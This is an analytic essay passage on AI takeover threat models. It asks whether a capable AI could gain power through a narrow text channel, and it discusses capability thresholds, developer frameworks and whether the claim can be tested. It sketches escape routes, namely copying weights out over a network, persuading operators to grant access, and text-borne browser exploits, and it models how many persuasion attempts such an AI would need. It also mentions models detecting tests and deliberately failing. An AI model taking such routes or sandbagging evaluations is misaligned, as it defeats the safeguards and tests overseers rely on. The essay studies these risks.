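In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will have settled on yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what you know, and that this sometimes fails. The example also shows that extra capability can hurt. An AI that finds an unguarded route to the internet may be in the intelligent player's position if its developers left the route open as a trap and it cannot tell.

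### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Critics often ask how exactly an AI would take power. Defenders can reasonably reply that someone can forecast a takeover without knowing the steps. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make this point. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you without being able to predict his moves, because if you could predict them all, you would play as well as he does.

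The chess example also shows how to avoid circularity. The grandmaster has a rating, which comes from games he has already played against other people. Chess strength is only the ability to win at chess, so without that record, "he will beat you because he is strong enough" would be as empty as the sentence about lifting a car. With it, the claim becomes "he will beat you because he regularly beats people who would beat you," which is informative and could turn out to be wrong. So an ability can be defined by success, provided that the successes that establish its level don't include the one you are trying to predict. This answers much of Hanson's charge. Even betterness would be a legitimate quantity if somebody could measure it on some tasks and use it to predict results on others.

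It is less clear what would serve as the rating in a contest between an AI and everyone who wants to stop it. The obvious candidates are scores on tests of reasoning, programming or persuasion. Developers can collect these without waiting for a takeover, so the scores don't depend on its outcome, but they measure performance on different tasks. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. You could not have learned this from the results of their match. To use test scores as a rating, a defender of the claim needs evidence that whatever they measure carries over to gaining power, as *g* carries over from one mental test to another.

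Another candidate is the record of historical contests that a more intelligent side has won, such as people against chimpanzees. These are closer to the right kind of contest, but we have only a few of them, and the winners usually had other advantages too. Chess ratings also come from games in which both players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI with a text window starts with much less than the people it would have to defeat.

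The chess comparison shows that someone can predict an AI's success without describing its plan. But the prediction avoids circularity only if people can measure the AI's ability beforehand, as a rating does for chess players, and have some reason to think that this ability predicts success through a narrow channel. Both conditions may well hold. If they don't, saying "it would win because it is much more capable" is like predicting that a stranger will win a chess match because he is the better player, when you have never seen him play.

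### Do safeguards "underestimate" a superintelligence?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss the view that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decide not to build it. They could keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, and keep it away from weapons of mass destruction. If it turned hostile anyway, they could switch it off. (Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn off the computers.)

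Their main answer to every proposal that relies on a chance arising after the system exists is that such proposals "underestimate the capabilities of a superintelligence". They appeal to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they say covers planning, persuasion and manipulation, and conclude that a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help.

The definition implies that the AI is better than people at planning and persuasion. But being better than people at something doesn't guarantee getting past a particular obstacle, as the Connect Four case shows.

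One way to test a passage like this is to replace "a superintelligence" with "something much better than people at thinking" and see which sentences are still convincing. The claim that it could make money by trading is still convincing, since some people already do. So is the claim that it would expect somebody to try to switch it off. It could plausibly store copies of itself on many networks if it already has a connection and other computers can run it. Swoboda and colleagues also say that it might work its way so deeply into power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. That takes more than intelligence, because somebody has to let it in or it has to break in. They think it would break in through software flaws that nobody else had found. They may be right, but showing this would take evidence about software flaws, which the definition of superintelligence doesn't provide.

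The answer isn't entirely circular, because it includes specific routes that a critic could investigate, several of which human criminals already use. The general charge of underestimation is suspicious, because anyone could make it against almost any safeguard, good or bad. It therefore can't be evidence that a particular safeguard is bad.

Swoboda and colleagues find the same fault in an argument they oppose, that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. They write that if its defenders count every apparent counterexample as one more human failing, the point becomes "trivially true" and "completely uninformative". Their own claim would be just as trivial if they took every failed safeguard as evidence of what a superintelligence can do, and every successful one as evidence that the system wasn't really a superintelligence.

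They handle the earliest chance, the decision not to build, much better. There they argue that new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Later events can strengthen or weaken this evidence.

The later safeguards could be examined in the same way. For the off switch, we would need to know how large the system is, how many outside computers could run it, how fast its connection is, and how soon its operators would notice something wrong. A one-terabyte system on a ten-megabit-per-second connection would need more than nine days to send out one copy of itself. To escape that way, it would have to go unnoticed for that long, find a faster connection, or send out something smaller that could serve the same purpose.

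## Attempts to state a concrete capability threshold

A defender who wants "sufficiently capable" to mean something definite has to name a capability threshold, a level of ability above which the any-channel argument holds. Several people have written down candidates, though usually for some other purpose, such as deciding when to start worrying or when to delay a release. We can put the same four questions to each of them:

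- Can we describe the ability without mentioning the takeover that it should explain?
- Can anyone measure it before the system has a chance to do serious harm?
- Would it be enough to gain power?
- Does the answer depend on the channel?

The strong reading of the argument holds only if the answer to the last question is no, because it requires one capability threshold that is enough for every channel of at least medium bandwidth.

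### Yudkowsky's list of dangerous abilities

In point 3 of his list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky gives examples of systems dangerous enough to make their first run the critical one. They include an AI that is:

- (a) smart enough to build a nanosystem (a system of molecular machines), with explicit permission to build it;
- (b) smart enough to build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission, and pay somebody to put the ingredients together;
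- (c) smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack;
- (d) smart enough to "treat humans as manipulable machinery", with any two-way channel to humans;
- (e) smart enough to improve itself until it can do (b) or (d).

The AI's owners give it a laboratory in (a) but not in (b), where it also has to be good at breaking out and hiring people. An AI that starts with less access has to be able to do more, so (a) and (b) are different thresholds for different channels.

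Neither threshold is circular, because building a nanosystem is a specific task distinct from taking over the world. However, the ability to do it is hard to test in advance. Developers could check whether a model can design a protein that folds into a requested shape, but they could fully test whether it can build self-copying machines only by letting it build some.

Item (c) depends partly on things outside the AI, namely how many computers have holes in their security and how much computing power the smarter successor would need. (The break-in itself is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which agents taking a cyber test compromised another company's systems.)

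Only (d) comes close to the any-channel argument, and it could mean either of two different things. On the stronger reading, the AI can get whatever behaviour it wants from anyone it talks to, as a mechanic can with an engine. That would be enough for the argument, but it is close to what critics mean by near-omnipotence, at least where people are concerned. On the weaker reading, the AI predicts people well and is good at nudging them. Researchers can measure that ability, but advertisers and con artists have it too, and it hasn't given them control of the world.

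There are many levels in between. For example, an AI might be able to get one careful professional in ten to break an important rule after an hour's conversation. This ability is specific, somebody could test it with volunteers and a harmless rule, and its definition doesn't refer to a takeover. Yudkowsky doesn't name a level of this kind, and he ends his list with "etcetera", so a system that fails every item on it isn't necessarily safe.

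### Superpowers and strategic planners

Bostrom proposed six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence*: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he counts an ability as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any single company or government would not have the hacking superpower unless it could out-hack all of them together.

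A system with all six would presumably win, but this threshold explains less than it seems to, because being stronger than everyone else combined is most of what winning means. Economic productivity is the clearest case, since an AI that produces more than the rest of the world economy already has enormous power. The ability to improve one's own intelligence is different, because a system could have it while sealed in a laboratory. Bostrom suggests that strong skills in AI research might let an AI build the social skills it lacks, but it would still need computers for that research, which someone would have to provide or fail to protect.

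Nobody has a unit for measuring civilisation's hacking ability. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way, and proposes studying narrower tasks instead. He treats hacking as partly a matter of predicting computer networks, and social manipulation as partly a matter of predicting people. In his model, how well a system predicts depends on how accurately and how fast it calculates, what it assumed before seeing any evidence, and what data it has. Its accuracy can't get better than perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It can't use intelligence to improve its starting assumptions, because by definition it held them before it learned anything. Better data can always help, but the system has to get it from outside.

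Benthall uses this model to argue against explosive self-improvement, but it also implies that a system's skill at manipulating someone depends partly on the channel. A system that answers one person's questions learns about that person mainly from the questions, and it would be better at manipulating them if it also had access to their emails.

Bostrom defines one explicit threshold, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient, careful agent with no opponents could use them to take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks human intelligence already exceeds it. The threshold doesn't help the any-channel argument, because it is defined by an outcome and assumes there are no opponents, while the argument is about whether an AI could beat its opponents.

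Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more careful to keep the cause apart from the effect. He declines to define the relevant systems as those that would transform society, since a transformation of that kind is "the result, not the cause". He looks for three properties instead:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done very well, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
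- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

The definition isn't circular even though it uses the word "power", because we can check that good strategists and good hackers can gain power in today's world without knowing anything about AI. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise and shifts as society and technology change. For example, if everyone had software that flagged manipulative messages, being the world's best persuader would bring less power.

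We can measure the first property by comparing a system with human experts. Planning is harder to detect, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that detecting it is easy. He counts MuZero as a planner. The program learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, since the model may not be choosing its words to advance any objective.

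None of the three properties depends on access. Carlsmith says a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent. His definition therefore applies to systems with any channel, but he doesn't claim that every system that meets it could gain power through any channel. He deliberately includes systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The first step in his six-step argument for catastrophe is building such systems. The fifth, which he gives a separate probability, is that their pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone.

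Carlsmith favours a more precise standard, a level of automation at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is easier to measure and seems more likely to be enough for gaining power. But in such a world people would probably have already put machines in charge of many things, so we would learn little from it about a system that has only a text window.

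### Being better than the other side

Another option is to define the threshold relative to other agents rather than as an absolute level. Yudkowsky does this when he calls anything "substantially smarter than you" a threat, and Benthall restates Bostrom's claim as one about having enough intelligence relative to other intelligent systems. A relative threshold doesn't require anything like omnipotence, and we can measure it by having the two sides compete at a less dangerous task than taking over the world.

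A threshold based on relative intelligence has a weakness, which is that being smarter isn't reliably enough to gain control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

The threshold also depends on who opposes the AI. An AI in a text window first faces one operator. If it persuades him to connect it to the internet, it faces his employer's security team, and if it gets past them and starts to gather serious resources, it may face several governments and their AI systems. Because the opposition gets stronger at each stage, an AI that starts far above the threshold may end up below it, although it may also have gained strength by then. Being "smarter than you" is therefore a comparison with the operator alone, while having "overpowering capabilities" requires being able to defeat the opponents at the last stage.

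A level of capability that would be enough for an AI to gain power this year may not be enough next year if defenders get access to AI systems that are just as good. How large a lead an AI would need is a separate dispute. People who make the modest-edge reply hold that a small lead could be enough.

### The thresholds developers use

AI companies have had to write down capability thresholds because they use them to make decisions. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level, for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical level, for abilities that could create a new kind of threat.

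A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI can test for this before release, and did. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the model it was about to launch as GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. As OpenAI describes the tests, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used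 two flaws new to the testers. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through a hardened browser's protections and went from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it released to a small group of vetted customers.

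So the Critical cyber level does well on the first two questions, but it doesn't mark the ability to take over through any channel, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. The company sets its thresholds by the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A criminal gang could do that much harm with a model's help without gaining any lasting power, and OpenAI designs its safeguards to stop such users as well as the model's own unauthorised actions. The level also depends on access, since OpenAI says that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". And breaking into a system is different from keeping control of it after its owners have noticed and started disconnecting equipment.

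One result should still worry anyone who relies on text-only access. Astra's browser attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file, and an HTML file is text. If software treats a model's answer as a web page instead of plain text, a text-only channel may also give the model access to the computer. A model that could exploit this would not have to persuade anybody, but it might have to get the attack right without a copy of the browser to practise on. Astra's testers presumably provided one.

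Persuasion is the ability that matters most for text that people read, and OpenAI has no threshold for it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI will handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no levels for it, on the grounds that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

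Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in September of that year. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the level under misuse, and Google DeepMind (2026) still calls it exploratory. To study manipulation, the company's researchers record people's attitudes and randomly assign them to a model with explicit instructions to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group that uses no AI. They then measure changes in people's attitudes and behaviour.

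An experiment like this measures an average effect over many people, which is the right measure if the concern is election manipulation. A model that changed the mind of one person in twenty could swing a close vote, but if it needed to persuade its only operator to break a rule, it would fail nineteen times out of twenty.

The Critical level for AI self-improvement also has two versions. A model would reach it by being a better AI research scientist than any human, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second version a lagging indicator, and it could lag considerably, since four months at four weeks per generation is enough for about four generations. Either version would show how fast abilities are growing, but not what they can achieve through a given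 channel.

The closest thing to a threshold for the any-channel argument is the top loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's governance framework. A model at this tier is better than the most expert humans at carrying out most complex projects, can act on its own for long periods, and can evade control in ways that monitoring doesn't reliably detect. OpenAI's examples include gaining resources and expanding "against active countermeasures". Including countermeasures takes defenders into account, but it also brings the threshold closer to describing loss of control itself. A model that met the threshold would also be good at hiding this from testers. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except for self-improvement.

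The older framework more obviously includes the outcome in the definition. In it, OpenAI describes "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes "that collectively constitute causing severe harm". If causing severe harm is part of the ability, the ability can't explain the harm. OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for this ability and lists it as an area for further research.

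OpenAI gives a risk a full set of levels only if it can measure the relevant ability, among other conditions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this limits the framework to specific, named risks. Yudkowsky's argument relies on strategies that nobody has thought of, so a company can't write tests for them. The levels may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

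### One model, two channels

In most of these candidates, access gets into the threshold somewhere, as a permission, a set of tools or a weak opponent. It seems better to admit this openly and treat the threshold as a function:

required capability = f(bandwidth, time, resources, defenders)

The capability an AI needs should fall as it gets more bandwidth, time or resources, and rise as its opponents get stronger. In some cases no capability is enough, as when the AI moves second at Connect Four against a perfect player. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) similarly analyses risks by considering the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability together.

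Suppose that an AI needs somebody to do it one improper favour, such as running a program without checking it, and wants a 90% chance of getting it. If each request works with probability p, and the AI can make n independent requests, then

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the AI makes only one request, p has to be 90%, which requires extraordinary persuasiveness. If it makes a thousand, p only has to be about 0.23%, so the AI needs to persuade about one person in 435.

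This example compares two channels for the same model, a text-only adviser with a single reader and an agent that one person has connected to the internet. The figures are only illustrative.

| | Text-only adviser | One person's agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 12,000 characters a day | Up to 108 gigabytes a day, at 10 megabits per second |
| Time | One improper request before the reader becomes wary | 1,000 requests before the user checks the logs |
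| Resources | None | A payment card with $500 on it and a rented server |
| Defenders | A reader who knows it is an AI and sees every word | A busy user, and strangers who don't compare notes |
| Success rate needed per request | 90% | 0.23% if nobody raises the alarm |

The agent can reach a thousand different people and needs to persuade only the most gullible of them, while the adviser must persuade the one reader it has. This difference matters more than the agent's bandwidth, which is about nine million times the adviser's, because a thousand emails would use only a tiny fraction of that bandwidth.

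Defenders can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that each refusal has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the whole attempt. If the agent has plenty of tries, its chance of succeeding before the alarm goes off is

p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

At p = 0.23%, this is only about 19%. To get back to 90%, the agent needs a p of about 8.3%, which is 36 times as high. So a fairly small amount of vigilance can raise the required capability a lot if people share what they notice.

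Getting one favour is a long way from gaining power, but the table also shows what bootstrapping would mean in practice. If the adviser asks only for internet access and the reader agrees, the adviser moves from the left column to the right, where the next favour is much easier to get. The any-channel argument amounts to the claim that a capable enough AI can always make such moves. For a text-only system, the first move may well be the hardest, but time could help, because a reader who has received excellent advice for a year may be less careful than he was on the first day.

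Defenders can also respond in ways that don't appear in any table. Skill at trading, for example, brings power only as long as other people keep trading with you. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI that was superb at trading shares might gather a significant part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner shut down its stock markets and make people trade in person on paper.

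Sometimes the same capability helps both attackers and defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in a report on cyber thresholds that companies must also weigh what their models do for defenders. For example, CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Once people install the fixes, the next AI will need to find something else to exploit. So the capability an AI needs to gain power may rise or fall as AI systems spread.

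### Does anyone need an exact threshold?

Defenders can reasonably answer that they don't have to say where the threshold is, because an AI is likely to pass it before anyone notices. Yudkowsky argues in points 12 to 14 of the list on MIRI's site that some problems may not appear at safe levels of intelligence. For example, an AI that has no real opportunity to replace its programmers may never show what it would do if it had one. On this view, a precise definition of the threshold would be useful, but it would be a mistake to wait for one.

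The developers' experience with their thresholds gives this some support. OpenAI had already built Astra when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it needed more than three weeks of further work to decide. A perfect score on a benchmark shows that a model's ability exceeds what the benchmark can measure, but not by how much. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

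Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten generations of models, and nobody can tell when a model passes it. Building three more generations then carries a 30% chance of passing it. This is a good reason to be careful, even without knowing which generation is the dangerous one.

Critics can reply that the calculation assumes the threshold lies within those ten generations. If there is an even chance that, for a particular channel, it lies far beyond them or doesn't exist, the 30% becomes 15%. If there is only a 1% chance that it lies within them, the figure is 0.3%. Defenders don't need an exact threshold, but they do need a reason to think it is within reach, and "people might not notice" isn't one. An unspecified threshold also gives no guidance about what access an AI should have. Unless we know how the required capability changes with the channel, we can't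 say how long taking away an AI's internet connection would keep people safe.

The standard a threshold must meet depends on its purpose. A threshold used as an alarm should be an ability that any dangerous system would have, even if some harmless systems have it too. Carlsmith's definition suits this purpose because he chose to include too many systems rather than too few. OpenAI does something similar when it treats a model as over the threshold because it can't rule that out. But predicting that an AI "will not find it difficult" to gain power, as Yudkowsky does in point 2, requires an ability that is enough to gain power. For a system with only a text window, nobody seems to have named a sufficient ability that they could also measure in advance.

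Critics who argue that limited access makes a model safe also assume a threshold they haven't measured. A developer who says that a model is harmless because it can only produce text is assuming that gaining power through text takes more capability than the model has.

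## Whether the claim can be tested before it is too late

If defenders of the claim can't name a level of ability that would let an AI gain power through text, critics can fairly ask whether any observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that nothing could refute. They want the theory to have consequences for the systems people use now, and consider it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has none. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of a hostile superintelligence that already exists. They end by comparing Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, because the two reason at length about "ultrapowerful beings" that don't exist.

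Barnett had made a similar complaint about MIRI before. He wrote that its researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, and that anyone who can make claims this sweeping with confidence should be able to make such predictions.

All three critics are founders of Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI labs train their models. Its long-term goal is "the automation of all valuable work in the economy", so they stand to lose if people become frightened of AI. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* said this made the essay hard to read in good faith. Another pointed out that MIRI's staff also earn their living from one side of the dispute, and Barnett replied that he had formed his views before he planned to start a company. Motives on either side don't determine whether the charge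 is right.

### Motives and abilities

Most of the essay, including three of its five main sections, is about what an AI would want, and very little is about what it could do. In one of those three sections, Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be plotting to poison everyone, and a friendly manner doesn't rule that out, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They think the same of the idea that helpful chatbots are hiding hostile goals.

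The three discuss power mainly in the fourth section, on whether developers can make AI safe by trial and error. They point out that many agents fall between the powerless and those that could easily take over the world. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They also grant that many generations of genetic engineering for intelligence would eventually produce enhanced humans who "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". Those enhanced humans would have bodies, money and votes, so this doesn't concede the any-channel argument. But the three never argue that a superintelligence would fail to gain power through a narrow channel.

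Their charge has to be adapted before it applies to that argument, and it then becomes weaker. An AI with bad motives has a reason to behave well while people are watching, so good behaviour says little about what it wants. But no AI can fake an ability it lacks. If a model talks a careful, forewarned volunteer into breaking a rule, it can do that, whatever its goals are. (It can fake an inability by failing on purpose, so failures tell us less than successes.)

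In a related reply, S.K., a pseudonymous writer who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, says that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. S.K. uses this to explain why models' present good behaviour is weak evidence about their motives. It also means that the absence of a takeover so far is no evidence against the any-channel argument, because defenders never said that models like these were capable enough.

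### A test nobody could learn from

The most direct test would be to give a superintelligence an ordinary channel to people and see whether it takes over. If it did, no one would survive to learn from the result, which is Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try. If it didn't, we would still learn little about whether it could, because it might have had no reason to or might be waiting.

The difficulty of testing the claim safely comes from the hazard itself, and would exist even if the people warning of it were completely honest. In the discussion of Hickey's *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted on LessWrong, one commenter asked how anybody would falsify the claim that a nuclear war involving hundreds of cities would be a disaster. Hickey answered that you can set off one bomb in a desert and work out the effects of a war from that, whereas nobody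 can safely test a superintelligence.

The reply shows that the claim's defenders aren't cheating, because it gives a good reason why they lack evidence, but they still lack it.

Whether the claim can be tested in time also depends on how sharply the dangerous systems differ from the ones before them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus objects that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp difference. He suggests that they may be assuming a jump in machine intelligence past some threshold, like the one that took humans past chimpanzees. If abilities grow gradually instead, researchers can learn more from experiments on weaker systems.

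Another reply is that we can sometimes predict the outcome of a process without predicting its course, as when we expect a grandmaster to win but can't foresee the moves. Barnett calls this kind of reply a cop-out when MIRI uses it. That is too harsh, but a defender of the claim still needs tests, because such a prediction depends on something like the grandmaster's rating, which people can measure beforehand.

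### Testing the parts

Nobody has observed a large nuclear war, but measurements of blast, fire and fallout support most of what we believe about one. Scientists still dispute how these effects would combine, for example how much the smoke would cool the climate. Tests of the any-channel argument's premises can give it the same sort of support.

One reader in the forum thread on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. Logic can show that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that a careful engineer would respond to the right message or that a ten-step plan would succeed against people trying to stop it.

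In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) usefully divides the problem into two questions, because people naturally become sceptical when someone credits an AI with "Godlike capabilities". He first asks, leaving AI aside, whether there is a simple recipe by which a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world. He then asks whether a superintelligence could find it. He is very worried that the answer to both is yes, but he thinks it possible that such recipes exist and even a superintelligence couldn't find them.

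Part of the argument about channels can also be tested now. Whether any message would get a bank's security staff to hand over a password depends on the staff, so the bank can investigate it today by hiring professionals to try to trick them. If the best professionals nearly always fail against staff who expect an attempt, that is some evidence that few such messages exist for an AI to find. If they often succeed, an AI wouldn't need to be very clever to get the password.

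Hickey complained that Bostrom offers a list of routes to disaster, so that when someone closes one "a new one will pop up". This is less of a trick than it sounds. One commenter replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways. Fixing one defect leaves others, but nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable for that reason. Each route that turns out to be closed should still lower our estimate of the danger, though we can close only the routes that someone has thought of.

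Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defended Bostrom in the same discussion but conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. He could recall only one such prediction, that the AI boom would not collapse, and he wasn't certain it was in the book.

### Why defenders give so few details

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about extinction from AI.

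The most convincing argument for the claim would be a detailed account of how an AI could gain power, but publishing one would create the danger. For example, to prove that some text could make almost anyone open a secure door, a defender of the claim would have to show people the text. Nielsen has heard an investor complain that pessimists never give a convincing account of how things would go wrong. He sympathises, but thinks the vagueness is something to celebrate.

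His second paradox is that a strong enough argument that a disaster is coming would lead people to prevent it. If someone had shown convincingly in the early 1940s that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one.

If people can describe a route to power in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. So when a defender of the claim explains exactly how the AI would escape, critics can reply that its developers would think of that too and block it. If the defender doesn't explain, critics can reply that he has nothing specific in mind.

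Nielsen thinks these make it hard for either side to argue well. A critic who shows that a particular plan would fail has shown this only for a plan that people could think of.

The third paradox gives defenders of the claim less of an excuse than it seems to, because people can often describe a task they can't perform. Most people who understand the instruction "find an unknown flaw in this browser within an hour" couldn't carry it out. Defenders have a good excuse for not publishing a step-by-step plan, but they could still list the abilities a takeover would require, and researchers could then watch for them.

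### Evidence short of a takeover

The rule that showed why a video of a falling apple can't favour Einstein over Newton also applies here:

(odds of the claim after a result) = (odds before) × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Let the claim be that developers will, within ten years, build a model that could gain power through a text-only channel. Suppose that researchers fix one such channel, an hour of written conversation with a careful professional who knows that the other party is an AI and has promised to keep a harmless but strict rule. They try three generations of models, each better than the last at other tasks. If the share of people who break the rule at least doubles from each generation to the next, the result is steep, and otherwise it is flat. These numbers are invented:

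- The claim has a 10% chance of being true before the experiment, so the odds are 1 to 9.
- If the claim is true, the chance of a steep result is 60%.
- If the claim is false, the chance of a steep result is 20%.

A steep result multiplies the original odds by 60/20, or 3, making them 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A flat result multiplies the original odds by 40/80, or a half, making them 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%.

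Anyone who would count a steep result as evidence for the claim must also count a flat result as evidence against it. If a defender says a flat result would mean nothing because the models weren't yet capable enough, they are saying that a flat result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A steep result would then also be equally likely either way, so they couldn't cite it as support. The same reasoning applies to the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer, such as the crowd that turned up for a parade a chatbot had invented. They have to accept that if people had ignored what chatbots wrote, that would have counted slightly against their claim.

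Deliberate failure makes the test less informative. S.K. thinks today's best models probably detect when people are testing them. Suppose a model on the way to being dangerous would deliberately fail half the time. The chance of a steep result if the claim is true then falls from 60% to 30%. A steep result would raise the probability that the claim is true from 10% to only about 14%, and a flat one would lower it to about 9%.

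Other observations could also move people, and researchers could make most of them without running a system that could take over:

| What to observe | Should move sceptics | Should move defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through a fixed channel | It grows in proportion to ability, or faster | It levels off while ability keeps rising |
| Operators who have had training and warnings | Each new model gets round the training | The same training keeps working on later models |
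| Long plans that nobody has rehearsed | Newer models succeed first time much more often | Newer models fail about as often as older ones |
| Failed attempts in security exercises | Defenders miss most of them | Defenders notice most of them and warn each other |
| A text-only model in a mock company | It soon talks staff into giving it more access | It ends the exercise with the access it started with |

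Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what "in proportion" means. A model whose test score rises from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, so a small rise in the score could be a large gain in ability.

### The protein-folding case

Yudkowsky thinks one objection of this kind has already proved unfounded. He recalls in *AGI Ruin* that when he first described an AI ordering proteins by email, critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without "planet-sized supercomputers". He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2.

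A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Simulating the movements of all the atoms as it folds takes an enormous amount of computing. AlphaFold 2 avoided this by learning from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, along with the sequences of related proteins. DeepMind said training took a few weeks on the equivalent of one or two hundred graphics processors.

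The critics, as Yudkowsky reports them, were wrong about this step. They seem to have assumed that predicting a protein's shape required simulating the folding, but a program far short of superintelligence predicted shapes without doing so. Anyone who claims that no possible mind could do a task should check whether they have ruled out only one method of doing it.

But Yudkowsky's story needs much more than this. A nanofactory would require many new proteins that assemble themselves correctly in a beaker, and designing a new protein to do a job is different from predicting the shape of one that already exists in nature. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure, but it is much less useful for predicting how the protein moves or what else it will stick to. There is also no collection of working nanofactories for a program to learn from.

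AlphaFold 2 refutes the claim that not even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. But by the odds rule, it barely changes the odds that the any-channel argument is right, because someone who doubts that an AI could take over by email might well have expected a program to predict protein shapes.

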